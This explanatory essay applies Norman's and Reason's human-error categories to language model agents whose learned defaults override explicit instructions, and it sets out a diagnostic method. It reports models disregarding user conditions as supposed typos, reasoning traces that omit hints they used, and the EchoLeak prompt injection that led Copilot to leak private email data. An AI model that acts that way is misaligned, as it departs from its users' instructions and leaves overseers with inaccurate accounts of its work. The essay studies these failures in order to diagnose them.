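# When learned defaults override explicit instructions in language model agents

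## Human slips and the learned defaults of language models

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task in steps. It reads files, runs commands and continues based on the results until the task is done. Agents mostly follow people's written instructions, but sometimes they do the more usual thing instead. For example, a web project's instruction file tells agents to install code libraries with a tool named pnpm. A developer asks for a feature that needs a new library, and the agent runs `npm install`, the command of an older and more common tool, even though the instruction was in the text the model received and nothing in the developer's request cancelled it. The command works, but the project now has two competing records of which library versions it depends on, so a later build may fail.

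The npm command is the model's *learned default*, which is what a model most often produces in a type of situation when no instruction specifies something else. The line about pnpm is an *explicit specification*, which is an instruction, definition or condition stated in the text given to the model. An *override* is a failure in which the output matches the learned default and contradicts the explicit specification. An agent that installed the library with an obscure third tool would also have disobeyed the instruction, but this would not be an override, because the learned default would be a poor explanation for the error.

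Psychologists have spent decades collecting, classifying and explaining human errors that resemble those of language model agents. They have named several kinds that look alike but need different remedies.

### Norman's account of action slips

The classic treatment of slips is *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981), by Donald Norman, a cognitive psychologist at the University of California, San Diego. Norman defined a slip as performing an action that the person did not intend. He excluded errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems, so in a slip the person starts with the right intention but carries it out wrongly. He examined roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 from his own collection and the rest from accident reports and other collectors, including the British psychologist James Reason. Such collections hold only the slips that somebody noticed, and they do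 not count the times the same person did the same thing correctly. They are therefore good for sorting errors into kinds but nearly useless for estimating how often each kind happens.

Norman's explanation is based on the *schema*, an organised unit of memory that can direct a piece of behaviour. An intention is the topmost, or parent, schema, and it activates child schemas for the parts of the action. For example, the intention to drive home activates schemas for braking, keeping speed and taking the right turns. A schema runs when its activation is high enough and the situation matches its triggering conditions well enough. Norman assumed that these trade off, so a very active schema can run even when the match is rather poor. This makes skilled action easy, because the driver only has to intend to go home and the child schemas then run largely on their own.

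It also leaves room for error. Norman's example is a trip to the fish shop, which is on almost the same route as his home, so he stores the trip as a deviation from the home route, with one extra schema that has to run at a particular point on the road. If that schema is not active enough when he gets there, he continues the usual drive and finds himself "home, fishless". The drive fits his definition of a *capture error*, a slip in which a frequent action sequence takes over from a less frequent one that resembles it. "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior," he wrote. One contributor to his collection, who had recently been playing cards, was counting pages at a copying machine and went from ten to jack, queen and king. In the oldest example, from 1890, William James describes absent-minded people who go up to change for dinner, take off one garment after another,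 and end up in bed.

Capture is one entry in a longer classification, which Norman arranged by the point at which the action goes wrong.

| Where the fault lies | Type of slip | What happens | Example from Norman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming the intention | Mode error | The person misjudges the situation and does what would suit another one | Typing text into an editor that is waiting for commands |
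| Forming the intention | Description error | The intention is too vague to pick out the right object | Putting the sugar bowl's lid on a coffee cup |
| Activating schemas | Capture error | A more frequent sequence takes over from a similar one | Counting pages as if they were playing cards |
| Activating schemas | Data-driven activation | Something in the surroundings sets off an action | Dialling the number of the room one is standing in front of |
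| Activating schemas | Associative activation | One idea brings up another that is strongly linked to it | Naming the wrong observatory |
| Activating schemas | Loss of activation | The intention fades while the behaviour goes on | Staring into the refrigerator, wondering why one came |
| Triggering schemas | False triggering | An active schema runs at the wrong moment | Answering "Good morning" with "Thirty-three" while counting steps |
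| Triggering schemas | Failure to trigger | A schema never runs | Forgetting to post a letter |

The rows of the table overlap. When his office telephone rang, a man picked up the receiver and bellowed "Come in" at it. Norman classed this as a mode error but added that it could also be a capture error, and he held that most slips have several causes. Even the missed fish shop can be described in two ways, since the home route was strong and the schema for the deviation was weak. The agent may have produced the npm command because it was the most common one in its training data, or copied it from an old page of the project's own documentation (data-driven activation, in Norman's terms), or the pnpm instruction may no longer have been in the text it was working from.

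Keeping an intention in mind does not guarantee that it controls the action. *The Psychology of Slips* (Sellen and Norman, 1992) describes someone who planned to lock the door and leave the chain off, but fastened the chain anyway, aware the whole time that this was not the plan. An agent can similarly repeat an instruction correctly in its written reasoning and then break it with its next command. The correct repetition is evidence that the instruction was available to the agent, but not that it affected what the agent did.

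People catch many slips as they happen, so Norman inferred that they have a monitoring mechanism separate from the one that selects and performs actions. This mechanism has to detect a discrepancy between intention and action, which can be hard because an intention such as "have some juice" is at a much higher level than the movements that fulfil it. One person poured orange juice into a coffee mug, drank it, and noticed the mistake only when they wanted coffee. The successful `npm install` is similarly hard to recognize as a slip because the library is installed, the feature runs, and no error message appears.

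### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Reason's scheme is wider than Norman's, which covers only actions that went astray from a sound intention. *OntoPret* (Ellis, Severyn and colleagues, 2025) summarises the version Reason published in 1990, the Generic Error-Modelling System, which separates slips and lapses from mistakes, and all of these from violations. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (Reason, 2008) distinguishes the first three by intention. If the person meant to act but the actions did not go as planned, the error is either a *slip*, which is a failure of execution, or a *lapse*, which is a failure of memory where the intention or instruction is no longer available when needed. If the actions went as planned but missed their goal, the plan was wrong, and the error is a *mistake*.

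His medical examples show the differences. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease has made a mistake. So has a junior doctor who doesn't adjust the dose because they don't know that kidney disease requires it.

The two mistakes belong to different levels of performance, a scheme Reason took from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. *Types of Error*, a teaching handout from De Montfort University, describes Rasmussen's three levels. Skill-based behaviour consists of highly practised routines that run without conscious control. Rule-based behaviour involves recognising a type of situation and applying a stored rule to it. Knowledge-based behaviour involves working out what the situation is, setting goals and planning.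 Slips and lapses occur at the skill-based level, and mistakes occur at the other two. The physician who picks the wrong formula makes a rule-based mistake, while the junior doctor who lacks the relevant fact makes a knowledge-based one.

A rule-based mistake can look exactly like a capture error because in both the person falls back on a familiar response. In Reason's example, a family doctor sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and misses the meningitis. The doctor has applied a normally good rule and overlooked the sign that it did not fit. The doctor had the situation wrong from the start, whereas the absent-minded driver knew where he was going. Similarly, when somebody alters one condition of a famous riddle and a model gives the famous answer, the model may have misread the riddle, or it may have registered the change and given the stock answer anyway. The answer alone is not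 enough to tell which happened.

*Violations* differ in that the person knows the rule and departs from it. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the next chapter of the same book, Reason describes them as usually deliberate and without malice, and he finds them at all three levels, from habitual corner-cutting to improvisation in an emergency. Some are caused by the rules themselves. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. But some couplings were too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only at the moment of contact, so a shunter who obeyed the rule could not couple those wagons. Reason argues that each accident adds a prohibition to the rule book, until the rules permit less than the job requires. He reports that bad procedures lay behind nearly 70 per cent of all human performance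 problems in the nuclear industry.

The first thing to check when examining an agent's failure is whether the agent could have followed the instruction and finished the job. If the instruction file bans a tool that the task requires, the agent's use of that tool is a poor example of an override, however familiar the tool is.

### Frequency gambling

Slips, lapses and mistakes have different origins but tend to produce the same kind of wrong response. James Reason explains nearly all of them with one principle. When inattention, forgetting, incomplete knowledge or ambiguous evidence leaves the mental process behind an action underspecified, the mind "defaults" to a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context.

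A children's game shows the principle. One child asks a string of questions whose answers are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, and then asks what you call the white of an egg. Nearly everyone gives the familiar answer, "yolk", even though a correct one, "the white", is in the question. Reason points to several causes that work together. The rhymes prepare people to say that sound, "yolk" is very strongly linked with "egg", the correct word "albumen" is rare, and real questions almost never contain their own answers.

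Reason calls this *frequency gambling*. When several stored patterns match a situation about equally well, people tend to choose the one they have used most. His slides, hosted by the Royal Aeronautical Society, list it with two other ways of searching memory: similarity matching, which looks for stored patterns that resemble the present cues, and conscious inference. The slides describe conscious work as slow, effortful and sequential, and long-term memory as fast and effortless. If the usual response is right in 95 of every 100 situations that look alike, always giving it is a good bet, which is why Reason calls the tendency adaptive. The errors all occur in the five cases where something has changed.

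*A conceptual framework for predicting error in complex human-machine environments*, by Freed and Remington at NASA's Ames Research Center, simulates human operators to warn interface designers of likely "habit captures". When the simulated operator does not use its limited cognitive resources to retrieve a relevant fact from memory, it relies on implicit default assumptions to make decisions, and it errs whenever those assumptions are false. A 1982 bus accident in Wales, which Reason recounts, follows this pattern closely. A driver took a double-decker along a route he normally drove with a single-decker, and a low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people. He told the inquest that he had forgotten which type of bus he had taken out that day.

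Frequency gambling is the closest human parallel to a learned default. When a request leaves a choice open, a model that picks the usual option has done what most people would want, so there is no error to explain. In an override, however, the text does specify the choice. Reason's principle then applies only if the underspecification is in the processing, meaning that the instruction was present but had too little influence when it should have determined the output.

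### When capture errors are likeliest

Reason calls capture errors "strong habit intrusions" and puts them at about 40 per cent of all absent-minded slips. One condition for them is a strong habit. People judge that they have done the intruding activity recently and often, and they slip most in kitchens, offices and other places they know well. In this sense absent-mindedness comes with skill, and beginners, who have no routine to fall into, are fairly safe from it.

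Another condition is that the intended and intruding activities resemble each other, especially at the start. They involve similar places, movements and objects, so their first steps are the same. For example, changing for dinner and getting ready for bed both begin with undressing. The last condition is that the person isn't paying attention when the two activities diverge, usually because of worry or distraction, and so continues with the routine. Paying attention at the wrong time can also cause errors. Someone who stops after an interruption to work out how far they have got in a routine may guess wrong and then repeat or skip a step.

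Reason observes that the habitual actions would have been right if the plan or surroundings had not changed. He singles out changes of goal that require leaving an established routine and changes in local conditions that require modifying one. A project that has switched package managers fits both descriptions. Human remedies such as checklists and forcing functions (design features that make the wrong action impossible or stop the work until someone corrects it) mostly act at the point where a person needs to depart from the routine.

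Two of the three conditions give testable predictions about language models. Overrides should be more common when the default is stronger and when the altered task looks more like the usual one. The condition about attention carries over less easily, because models do not daydream as people do. But a model does have to pick out one line of instruction when it matters, from what may be hundreds of pages of other text.

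### How a language model comes to have defaults

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the probability of a whole passage is a product of single steps:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

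The text to the right of each bar is the *context*, all the text the model can use when it produces its next output. In the first stage of training, *pretraining*, developers run the model on a huge collection of web pages, books and program code. At each token, they adjust its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that came next.

Pretraining pushes a model towards matching the frequencies in its data. Suppose that in a certain kind of program 95 of every 100 authors used library A and the other five used library B, and that nothing earlier in the text indicates which. If the model gives A the probability q, its average penalty is −0.95 log q − 0.05 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.95. If the program that picks the tokens then always takes the most probable one, the output will use library A every time, even though only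 95 per cent of authors did.

An instruction works by changing the context. Adding "use library B" should raise the probability that the model chooses B from 0.05 to nearly 1, and in a capable model it usually does. When the probability rises only part of the way, identical runs can produce different choices by chance. At a probability of 0.97, about three runs in a hundred use the wrong library, so one correct run is weak evidence that the model will follow the instruction reliably.

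After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably do what the text asks. It may well follow a question with more questions, as on an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good answers. They also have it produce its own answers and reinforce those that human raters or automatic checks score highly. For code, the check may be whether the program passes its tests. Many models also learn at this stage to write a *reasoning trace*, text they produce while working towards an answer. Following instructions is therefore also a learned behaviour, added to what the model learned in pretraining.

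Developers turn a model into an agent by running it in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model produces text, some of which the program interprets as commands. The program runs the commands, adds the results to the context and calls the model again. Coding agents usually also receive a *context file*, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which holds a project's standing instructions. The model's weights do not ordinarily change during this process. A new employee told to use pnpm may form the habit within a week, but an agent starts each session with its old default and depends on the context file every time.

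Long tasks give an agent more chances to make an error. If an agent reaches n points where its default conflicts with its instructions, and follows the default at each with probability p, the chance of at least one override is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent and n is 100, the chance is about 63 per cent. The formula assumes the points are independent, but they rarely are, because once an agent has written code for one library, it has more of that library in its context from then on.

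Learned defaults come from both stages of training. Models default to the popular library, the usual wording of a riddle and the ordinary meaning of a word because these are common in the pretraining data. Some of these defaults are out of date, because the data contain years of examples for an old version of a tool and few or none for a version released last month. Later training adds conventions that may have been rare in the original text, such as headings and bullet points, explanatory comments in code, and offers of further help at the end of an answer. When a user asks for only a number and gets a paragraph, the cause is probably a default from this later training. Developers intend some defaults, such as refusing to help build weapons, to withstand contrary instructions, so those refusals should not be counted as overrides.

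Habits vary from person to person, though Reason notes that some situations are *error traps*, which keep producing the same error in different people. Every copy of a given model has the same weights, so a trap for one copy is a trap for all of them, in every project where the situation comes up. This makes a bad default more harmful but also much easier to study. An investigator can restart the model from the same text a hundred times, with and without the instruction, which is impossible with a person.

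## Confirming and classifying an override

A developer who finds `npm install` in an agent's command history has evidence that the agent acted against an instruction, but not yet that a learned default overrode it. Several ordinary faults can produce the same command. For example, the program around the model may never have passed on the instruction file, or the file may also contain an old setup guide with instructions to use npm. Before looking for causes, an investigator should answer four questions in the order below, because the early ones take little effort and may make the rest unnecessary.

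1. Was the instruction in the context at the moment of the action?
2. Was the instruction unambiguous?
3. Can the model do the task when no habit competes?
4. Does the wrong output match what the model does with no instruction?

### Context, wording and ability

An instruction can be in a project's files without being in the model's context. The *scaffolding*, the program around the model, may load a context file only from the top folder, or cut it off at a certain length. In a long session, it may replace earlier text with a summary that omits the instruction. The exact text sent in the model call just before the wrong command shows whether the instruction was in context.

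A team that kept only the finished code cannot recover that text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records an investigator needs, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, the results of tool calls, the scaffolding's logs and the reasoning traces. Rerunning the incident also requires the exact model version and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. These records expire; the paper notes that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If the instruction is missing from the recovered text, the investigator can stop, because the failure is either a lapse, if the instruction was there earlier in the session, or a scaffolding fault, if it never arrived.

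Vague wording can make it unclear whether an agent broke an instruction. An agent that writes two paragraphs has clearly broken an instruction to "produce a three-sentence summary", but may not have broken one to "produce a concise summary". Instructions can also conflict. If the context file names pnpm and the user's request contains a pasted npm command, it is unclear which should win. One test is to show the whole context to two colleagues who don't know what the agent did and ask them which command it requires. If they disagree, the case is too unclear to count as an override.

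A benchmark's answer key needs the same scrutiny. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on familiar problems with altered conditions, and two of the answers to its ten printed sample problems are wrong. One problem asks for the real solutions of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, and the key gives 3 and −1. But the denominator is zero at x = −1, so the only solution is 3, and a model that gives this answer is marked wrong. In another problem, the key gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84. A third sample asks for the least value of a sum in which one term can get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it, so no least value exists. Anyone who counts failures on such items as overrides will include some correct answers.

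Investigators ask about ability because a model that cannot do a task will fail at it with or without a competing habit. The test should require the same skill in a setting that doesn't trigger the habit. In the package manager case, the investigator can ask the model to write the pnpm command that adds a named library in an empty project. If the model gets the syntax wrong there too, the problem is missing knowledge. The control has to be about as hard as the original task, which is easy to arrange for one command but much harder for a mathematical puzzle.

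### An invented example of the default check

To find the default, the investigator removes the instruction and leaves everything else in place. In a hypothetical example, a team has saved the context of a failed session from just before the agent installed a library. The team runs the model from that point 200 times with the instruction to use pnpm, 200 times with that instruction deleted, and 200 times with an instruction to use npm instead.

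| What the agent did | pnpm line | No line | npm line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran pnpm | 176 | 6 | 1 |
| Ran npm | 18 | 184 | 198 |
| Ran yarn, another package manager | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Edited the dependency list by hand | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The default is npm, which the model uses in 92 per cent of runs when nothing tells it otherwise. The instruction brings that down to 9 per cent, so it works most of the time. The model made 24 errors with the pnpm line in place, and 18 of them equal the default:

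share of errors that equal the default = 18 / 24 = 75 per cent

The failure rate is 12 per cent and the override rate is 9 per cent, so overrides account for 75 per cent of failures. That share is uncertain because there were so few failures, and a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 55 to 88 per cent.

If the pnpm line had no effect in those 24 runs, they should resemble the 194 runs that lacked the line and did not use pnpm. Of those 194, 184 (95 per cent) used npm. At that rate, about 23 of the 24 errors would be npm commands, but the team found 18. Most of the gap comes from four runs in which the agent edited the dependency list by hand, which it never did without the line. The team should read those four separately, because pnpm may have been missing from the test machine and the agent may have been looking for a workaround.

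As the npm column shows, the model errs in 2 runs of 200 when the instruction agrees with the default, compared with 24 when the instruction opposes it. If the two error rates were equal, general carelessness with instruction files would explain the failures just as well as the default does. This comparison matters most when there are only two possible outputs, such as indenting code with tabs or with spaces. Any error against an instruction that opposes the default then produces the default, so the share of errors that match the default is 100 per cent whatever the cause.

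Deleting the line telling the model to use pnpm may not remove every cue about which package manager to use. If the project's documentation is full of npm commands, the runs without the line measure the documentation's influence as well as the habit from training. An existing pnpm lock file influences the model toward pnpm instead. Further runs in a bare project separate the habit from training from the influence of the project's files.

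### When the wrong answers are not the usual answers

The default check can overturn a diagnosis that looks obvious. In *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025) gave models three classic optimisation problems in textbook form and in an inverted form. The goal in graph colouring is to colour the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that no two connected points share one. In the inverted version, no two *unconnected* points may share a colour. The knapsack problem is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, and its inverted version is to find the least valuable set that weighs at least a given amount. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and its inverted version is to find the longest. The researchers adjusted the data of each inverted problem to make it exactly as hard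 as its textbook partner, so a lack of ability would not explain worse results on the inverted version.

OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o did worse on the inverted versions of all three when it worked step by step after seeing one solved example, and its loss on graph colouring was nearly total.

| Problem | Textbook version solved | Inverted version solved | Wrong inverted answers that were right for the textbook version |
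|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 60.0% | 0.7% | 28.6% |
| Knapsack | 50.0% | 45.3% | 0.6% |
| Travelling salesman | 37.3% | 28.0% | 0.9% |

Duchnowski and colleagues tested whether models that failed on slightly changed versions of famous problems had missed the change and solved the original. They checked whether each wrong answer would have been the best answer to the textbook problem with the same data. On average, only 10 per cent met this test. When GPT-4o instead wrote a program for an exact solver to run, 16 per cent did. Most of the failures were therefore not overrides.

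Nearly all the matches come from graph colouring, so the average hides a large difference between the problems. The knapsack errors do not look like a reversion to habit. In 73 per cent of them, the chosen items weighed more than the textbook limit allows, as the inverted problem requires. The model apparently applied the new rule but failed to find the lowest-value set that satisfied it.

The 10 per cent figure also somewhat underestimates overrides, because it counts only answers that are optimal for the textbook problem. GPT-4o finds the best textbook colouring 60 per cent of the time, so if it had treated every inverted colouring problem as a textbook one, only about 60 per cent of its answers would have matched. The match rate of 28.6 per cent therefore suggests that it reverted to the textbook task in nearly half of its colouring errors. The same correction gives 1 per cent for knapsack,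 2 per cent for the travelling salesman, and an average of about 17 per cent across the three problems. This estimate is rough, since it assumes that the model would succeed at its usual rate whenever it reverted. The conclusion still holds for the three problems together, but it is much weaker for graph colouring.

### Signs of a slip, lapse, mistake or violation

After confirming an override, an investigator still has to identify its cause. Most classifications of agent failures sort them by the part of the work that went wrong. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, collects more than sixty named categories of failure and groups them into six clusters, including tool use and planning. Such a scheme would class the npm command as a tool-use error, whatever produced it. Reason's scheme depends on how the action relates to the plan, so applying it requires a record of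 the process. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) makes this point about people. Planning errors and memory failures happen away from the spreadsheet and leave few traces in it, so an inspector who looks only at the finished file is likely to miss many errors.

The text an agent writes before it acts is the closest thing it has to a plan, so the table adapts Reason's four types to that text. Lapses fail the check on context, but the table includes them because they look the same as the other types from the outside.

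| Type | What the record shows | Rerun that would support the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The instruction is in the context and the model's plan adopts it correctly, but the action follows the default | Identical runs differ, and most of them get it right |
| Lapse | The instruction appeared earlier but is missing from the text behind the failing action | Putting the line back, and changing nothing else, corrects the output |
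| Mistake | The instruction is in the context, the plan contains a wrong reading of it or of the situation, and the action carries out that plan | Rewording the condition or supplying a missing fact corrects the plan |
| Violation | The plan restates the instruction correctly and gives a reason for departing from it | Removing the reason restores compliance |

Suppose the pnpm line was in the context and the agent ran npm anyway. This is a slip if the agent had written that the project uses pnpm. It is a mistake if the agent had written that the line applies only to another folder, when it applies everywhere. It is a violation if the agent had written that pnpm is the rule here but npm would be quicker. The remedies differ because a clearer sentence in the context file might help with the misread scope but would do little for an agent that had already restated the rule correctly.

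Often the trace does not mention the instruction, and the table cannot classify the override. Reason's own categories are not sharply separated here, since he counts some failures of recognition as slips, such as when a train driver sees a red signal as green because it has always been green at that point. He links errors of this kind to the Harrow rail disaster of 1952. The model may have made a similar error, or it may never have connected the instruction with the task. Such traces may be common. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), models went straight into building a solution in 36 per cent of traces on algorithmic problems and 45 per cent on diagnostic ones, whereas successful traces typically began by picking out the relevant features of the problem. An incident log can reasonably record overrides that the trace does not explain as "override,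 type undetermined".

Even serious incidents can't be classified without a trace of what the model did. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to users' email. An attacker could send a message with hidden instructions that led the assistant to disclose private data. Ezell and colleagues suggest that the model may have failed to tell the attacker's commands from the user's requests, or may have recognized the commands as malicious and complied anyway. The first would roughly be a mistake and the second a violation, but there isn't enough public information to tell which occurred. The severity of the outcome doesn't help either. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason warns against assuming that a disaster must have been caused by a huge blunder, when the cause is often a commonplace slip.

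When a model is shown its output and asked to reconsider, failure to find an error may reflect the amount of reasoning more than the type of error. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports that, on tasks with several correct solutions, models that reasoned briefly rarely found their earlier errors when asked to look again, while models that reasoned at length did so far more often. This is a reason for caution in using self-correction to classify an error as a slip, even though people notice many of their own slips.

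### The ReasoningTrap study

Jang and colleagues built a test set, ReasoningTrap, for failures in which a model takes in a condition but follows the familiar solution anyway. It contains 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. For the mathematics, they started with 90 problems from AIME, an American school competition, and 130 of the hardest from the MATH500 collection. A language model wrote five altered versions of each, and an automatic filter and a human check cut these 1,100 to 34 AIME variants and 50 MATH500 variants. The puzzles are variations on ten well-known ones, mostly changed so that the answer becomes trivial. In one, a car arrives at a partly full garage with infinitely many spaces, so the attendant can send it to an empty space. In the famous version, the hotel is full and the guests must change rooms to make space.

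Their main measure, p-pass@1, leaves out runs in which the model seems to have missed the condition:

p-pass@1 = (runs that perceived the condition and answered correctly) / (runs that perceived the condition)

Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was judged to have perceived the condition in 96 per cent of its puzzle runs when it reasoned at length, but it answered correctly in only 38 per cent of those. An accuracy score alone would not distinguish these failures from misreadings.

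Researchers used the measure to compare *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long trace before answering, with base models that answer more directly. All the models date from 2024 and 2025. The cleanest comparison comes from those that can work either way.

| Base model and reasoning counterpart | Altered AIME problems, base / reasoning | Altered puzzles, base / reasoning |
|---|---|---|
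| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off / on | 46.2% / 24.1% | 74.2% / 38.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off / on | 45.1% / 33.3% | 74.3% / 38.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off / on | 57.8% / 57.0% | 80.0% / 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off / on | 58.6% / 50.5% | 70.1% / 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 / DeepSeek R1 | 54.7% / 49.1% | 66.2% / 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 59.1% / 49.2% | 40.9% / 39.1% |

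The reasoning version scores lower in every row, but the gap varies widely. Both Qwen3 models lose about half their puzzle score, while Gemini 2.5 Flash loses almost nothing. On the AIME variants, the margins of error are around seven points either way, so several of those differences could be due to chance. On the MATH500 variants, OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored higher than the base models beside it.

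The term "perceived" overstates what the procedure measures. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, read the first 15 paragraphs of each run's output and was told to answer "true" if any part of them resembled any step of the correct solution. A "true" is therefore closer to showing that the run began along the right lines than that it registered the condition. The procedure may also favour the base models. Their answers are short, so 15 paragraphs can contain the whole solution, and a run that reached the right answer is then very likely to count as having perceived the condition. With a reasoning model, the judge sees only the opening of the output.

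Plain accuracy is a useful cross-check on this. Qwen3-235B's accuracy on the puzzles falls from 65 to 38 per cent when reasoning is on, so that gap does not depend on the judge. For the pair in the last row, p-pass@1 puts the base model slightly ahead, but QwQ-32B solved 38 per cent of all its puzzle runs and the base model solved 30 per cent.

The study has fairly good evidence on ability. Qwen3-32B with reasoning solved 73 per cent of the original AIME problems and 30 per cent of the altered ones, although memorized solutions may explain some of its success on the originals. The default check is missing because Jang and colleagues did not report how many wrong answers matched the original answer, even though they stored that answer with each problem and chose alterations that changed it. The result on inverted problems makes this a serious gap. Without that count, the scores show that models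 fail on altered problems but not how many of the failures are overrides.

They did compare the reasoning itself with the familiar solution, using a program that split each trace into paragraphs and measured whether each one was closer in meaning to the original problem's solution or to the altered one's. The share closer to the original is the *contamination ratio*. Accuracy hardly changed until the ratio reached about 40 per cent, then dropped sharply. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the familiar solution took up a growing share of the text as the reasoning went on. This fits a gradual shift towards the usual method, but closeness in meaning is a crude measure. A paragraph that describes the usual method in order to reject it would probably count as contaminated, which may be why moderate contamination had so little effect on accuracy.

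Jang and colleagues also describe three patterns in the contaminated traces, and these are not all the same type of error. In *Interpretation Overload*, the model considers several readings of a plain condition and may switch between them partway. Its final plan rests on a wrong reading, so this pattern counts as a mistake.

In *Input Distrust*, the model assumes that the user made a typing or translation error. One altered puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. This cannot be a slip, because the model wrote down a plan to disregard the condition and then carried it out. It is a mistake if the model concluded that the user meant something else, and a violation if it accepted the condition as written but disregarded it. Some cases show signs of both.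 In a puzzle about breeding rabbits, a model dismissed the condition "permanently infertile" as trivial and replaced it with "temporarily infertile", which restored the familiar number sequence. The replacement looks like a misreading, but calling the condition trivial looks like giving a reason to depart from it.

It is often useful for a model to doubt its input, since users make typing errors and usually want the model to work out what they meant. But a reminder to follow the instructions may then fail to address the problem, because the model already describes itself as following what the user meant. Telling the model that the text contained no typos only partly helped.

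The remaining pattern, *Partial Instruction Attention*, is the closest to a slip, like that of the driver who sees a green signal out of habit. The model follows one part of the instructions, usually the later or more prominent part, and the rest has no visible effect. The published scores do not separate the three patterns, so readers cannot tell from a low p-pass@1 which one a model is prone to.

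### Objections to using these categories

A slip requires an intention, and it is unclear what a model could intend apart from what it produces. The model generates both the plan and the command by the same process, one token at a time. If an agent writes "use pnpm" and then runs npm, a sceptic can fairly say that it produced two inconsistent pieces of text with no intention behind either, and so did not fail to carry out an intention.

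An override can be confirmed without knowing what goes on inside the model. In a 2005 report on human error, Salvatore Massaiu argues that error is a normative concept, because calling something an error means comparing an event with a standard of correct performance. For an override, that standard is the user's written instruction. Ezell and colleagues take a similar approach to the "cognitive errors" in their framework, which they sort into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. They treat these as labels for observable flaws that suggest hypotheses, and they don't assume a human-like mental state.

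The objection has more force against the distinction between slips and mistakes, which does require a plan. If a model answers an altered riddle in one word, there is no plan on record, so the error can't be classified as either. Asking the model afterwards what it meant to do gives only weak evidence, since it may compose a plausible explanation from the text of the session, as it would for a session that wasn't its own. When an agent has written a plan, "slip" can be shorthand for a failure where the plan follows the instruction but the action does not. The term is useful only if such failures respond to different remedies from failures in which the plan itself is wrong, which experiments can test.

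It is harder to tell whether a model's written reasoning affects its output. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it changed in 74 to 88 per cent of cases on five of six tasks. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive, its answer changed in 0.1 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote up to eleven diagnostic steps on medical questions, and removing any one of them changed the answer less than 2 per cent of the time. Asking a model to explain why each step was necessary produced more steps but barely changed how much they affected the answer.

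A model can score low here even if it used its reasoning to reach the answer. If a review contains four signs of displeasure, deleting one should not change the verdict, and it wouldn't for a careful human reader either. When Basu and Chakraborty wrote reviews with conflicting signals, the share of steps that mattered rose to around 30 per cent in three models that had scored low on ordinary reviews. Still, the models differ enough that some models' traces deserve more trust than others'. Basu and Chakraborty also cite earlier experiments in which reasoning models used a hint to reach their answer but mentioned doing so in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. A trace that gives no reason for breaking a rule is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

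Mention of a familiar problem is also weak evidence of an override on its own. DeepSeek R1 named graph colouring, or something closely related, in every inverted colouring problem that Duchnowski and colleagues gave it. It still solved 38 per cent of those in their randomly generated set, and it often noted that the problem was not the textbook one.

If the software allows it, an investigator can edit the trace. Suppose a model wrote that the user's condition must be a typo and then gave the usual answer. The investigator deletes that sentence and has the model continue from that point many times. If the model answers correctly much more often, the sentence helped cause the usual answer, which supports a diagnosis of a mistake or a violation in a way that reading the trace alone could not. If nothing changes, the override probably had another cause.

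Some safety researchers doubt that "human error" explains anything, even when people make the error. Erik Hollnagel has argued that people apply the term in hindsight, and that the same everyday adjustments produce both successes and failures. In *Disinheriting Fitts and Jones '47*, Dekker claims that error classification betrays the work that founded the study of human factors in aviation. Paul Fitts and his colleague Jones examined pilots' errors just after the Second World War and found much of the explanation in cockpit design. Someone who classifies an event as a "capture error" may think they have explained it when they have only named it. In *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners*, Dekker adds that counting errors creates an illusion of control and may lead to neither insight nor improvement.

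Part of this criticism applies fully to agents. Calling a failure a "capture error" explains nothing until somebody shows which default was at work, how strong it was, and what in the context failed to outweigh it. The case against counting errors is weaker for agents, because rerunning them from a saved context provides a known number of runs and a comparison. The count still depends on somebody's standard for what is an error, so the instruction's wording and the answer key need checking before anything else is recorded.

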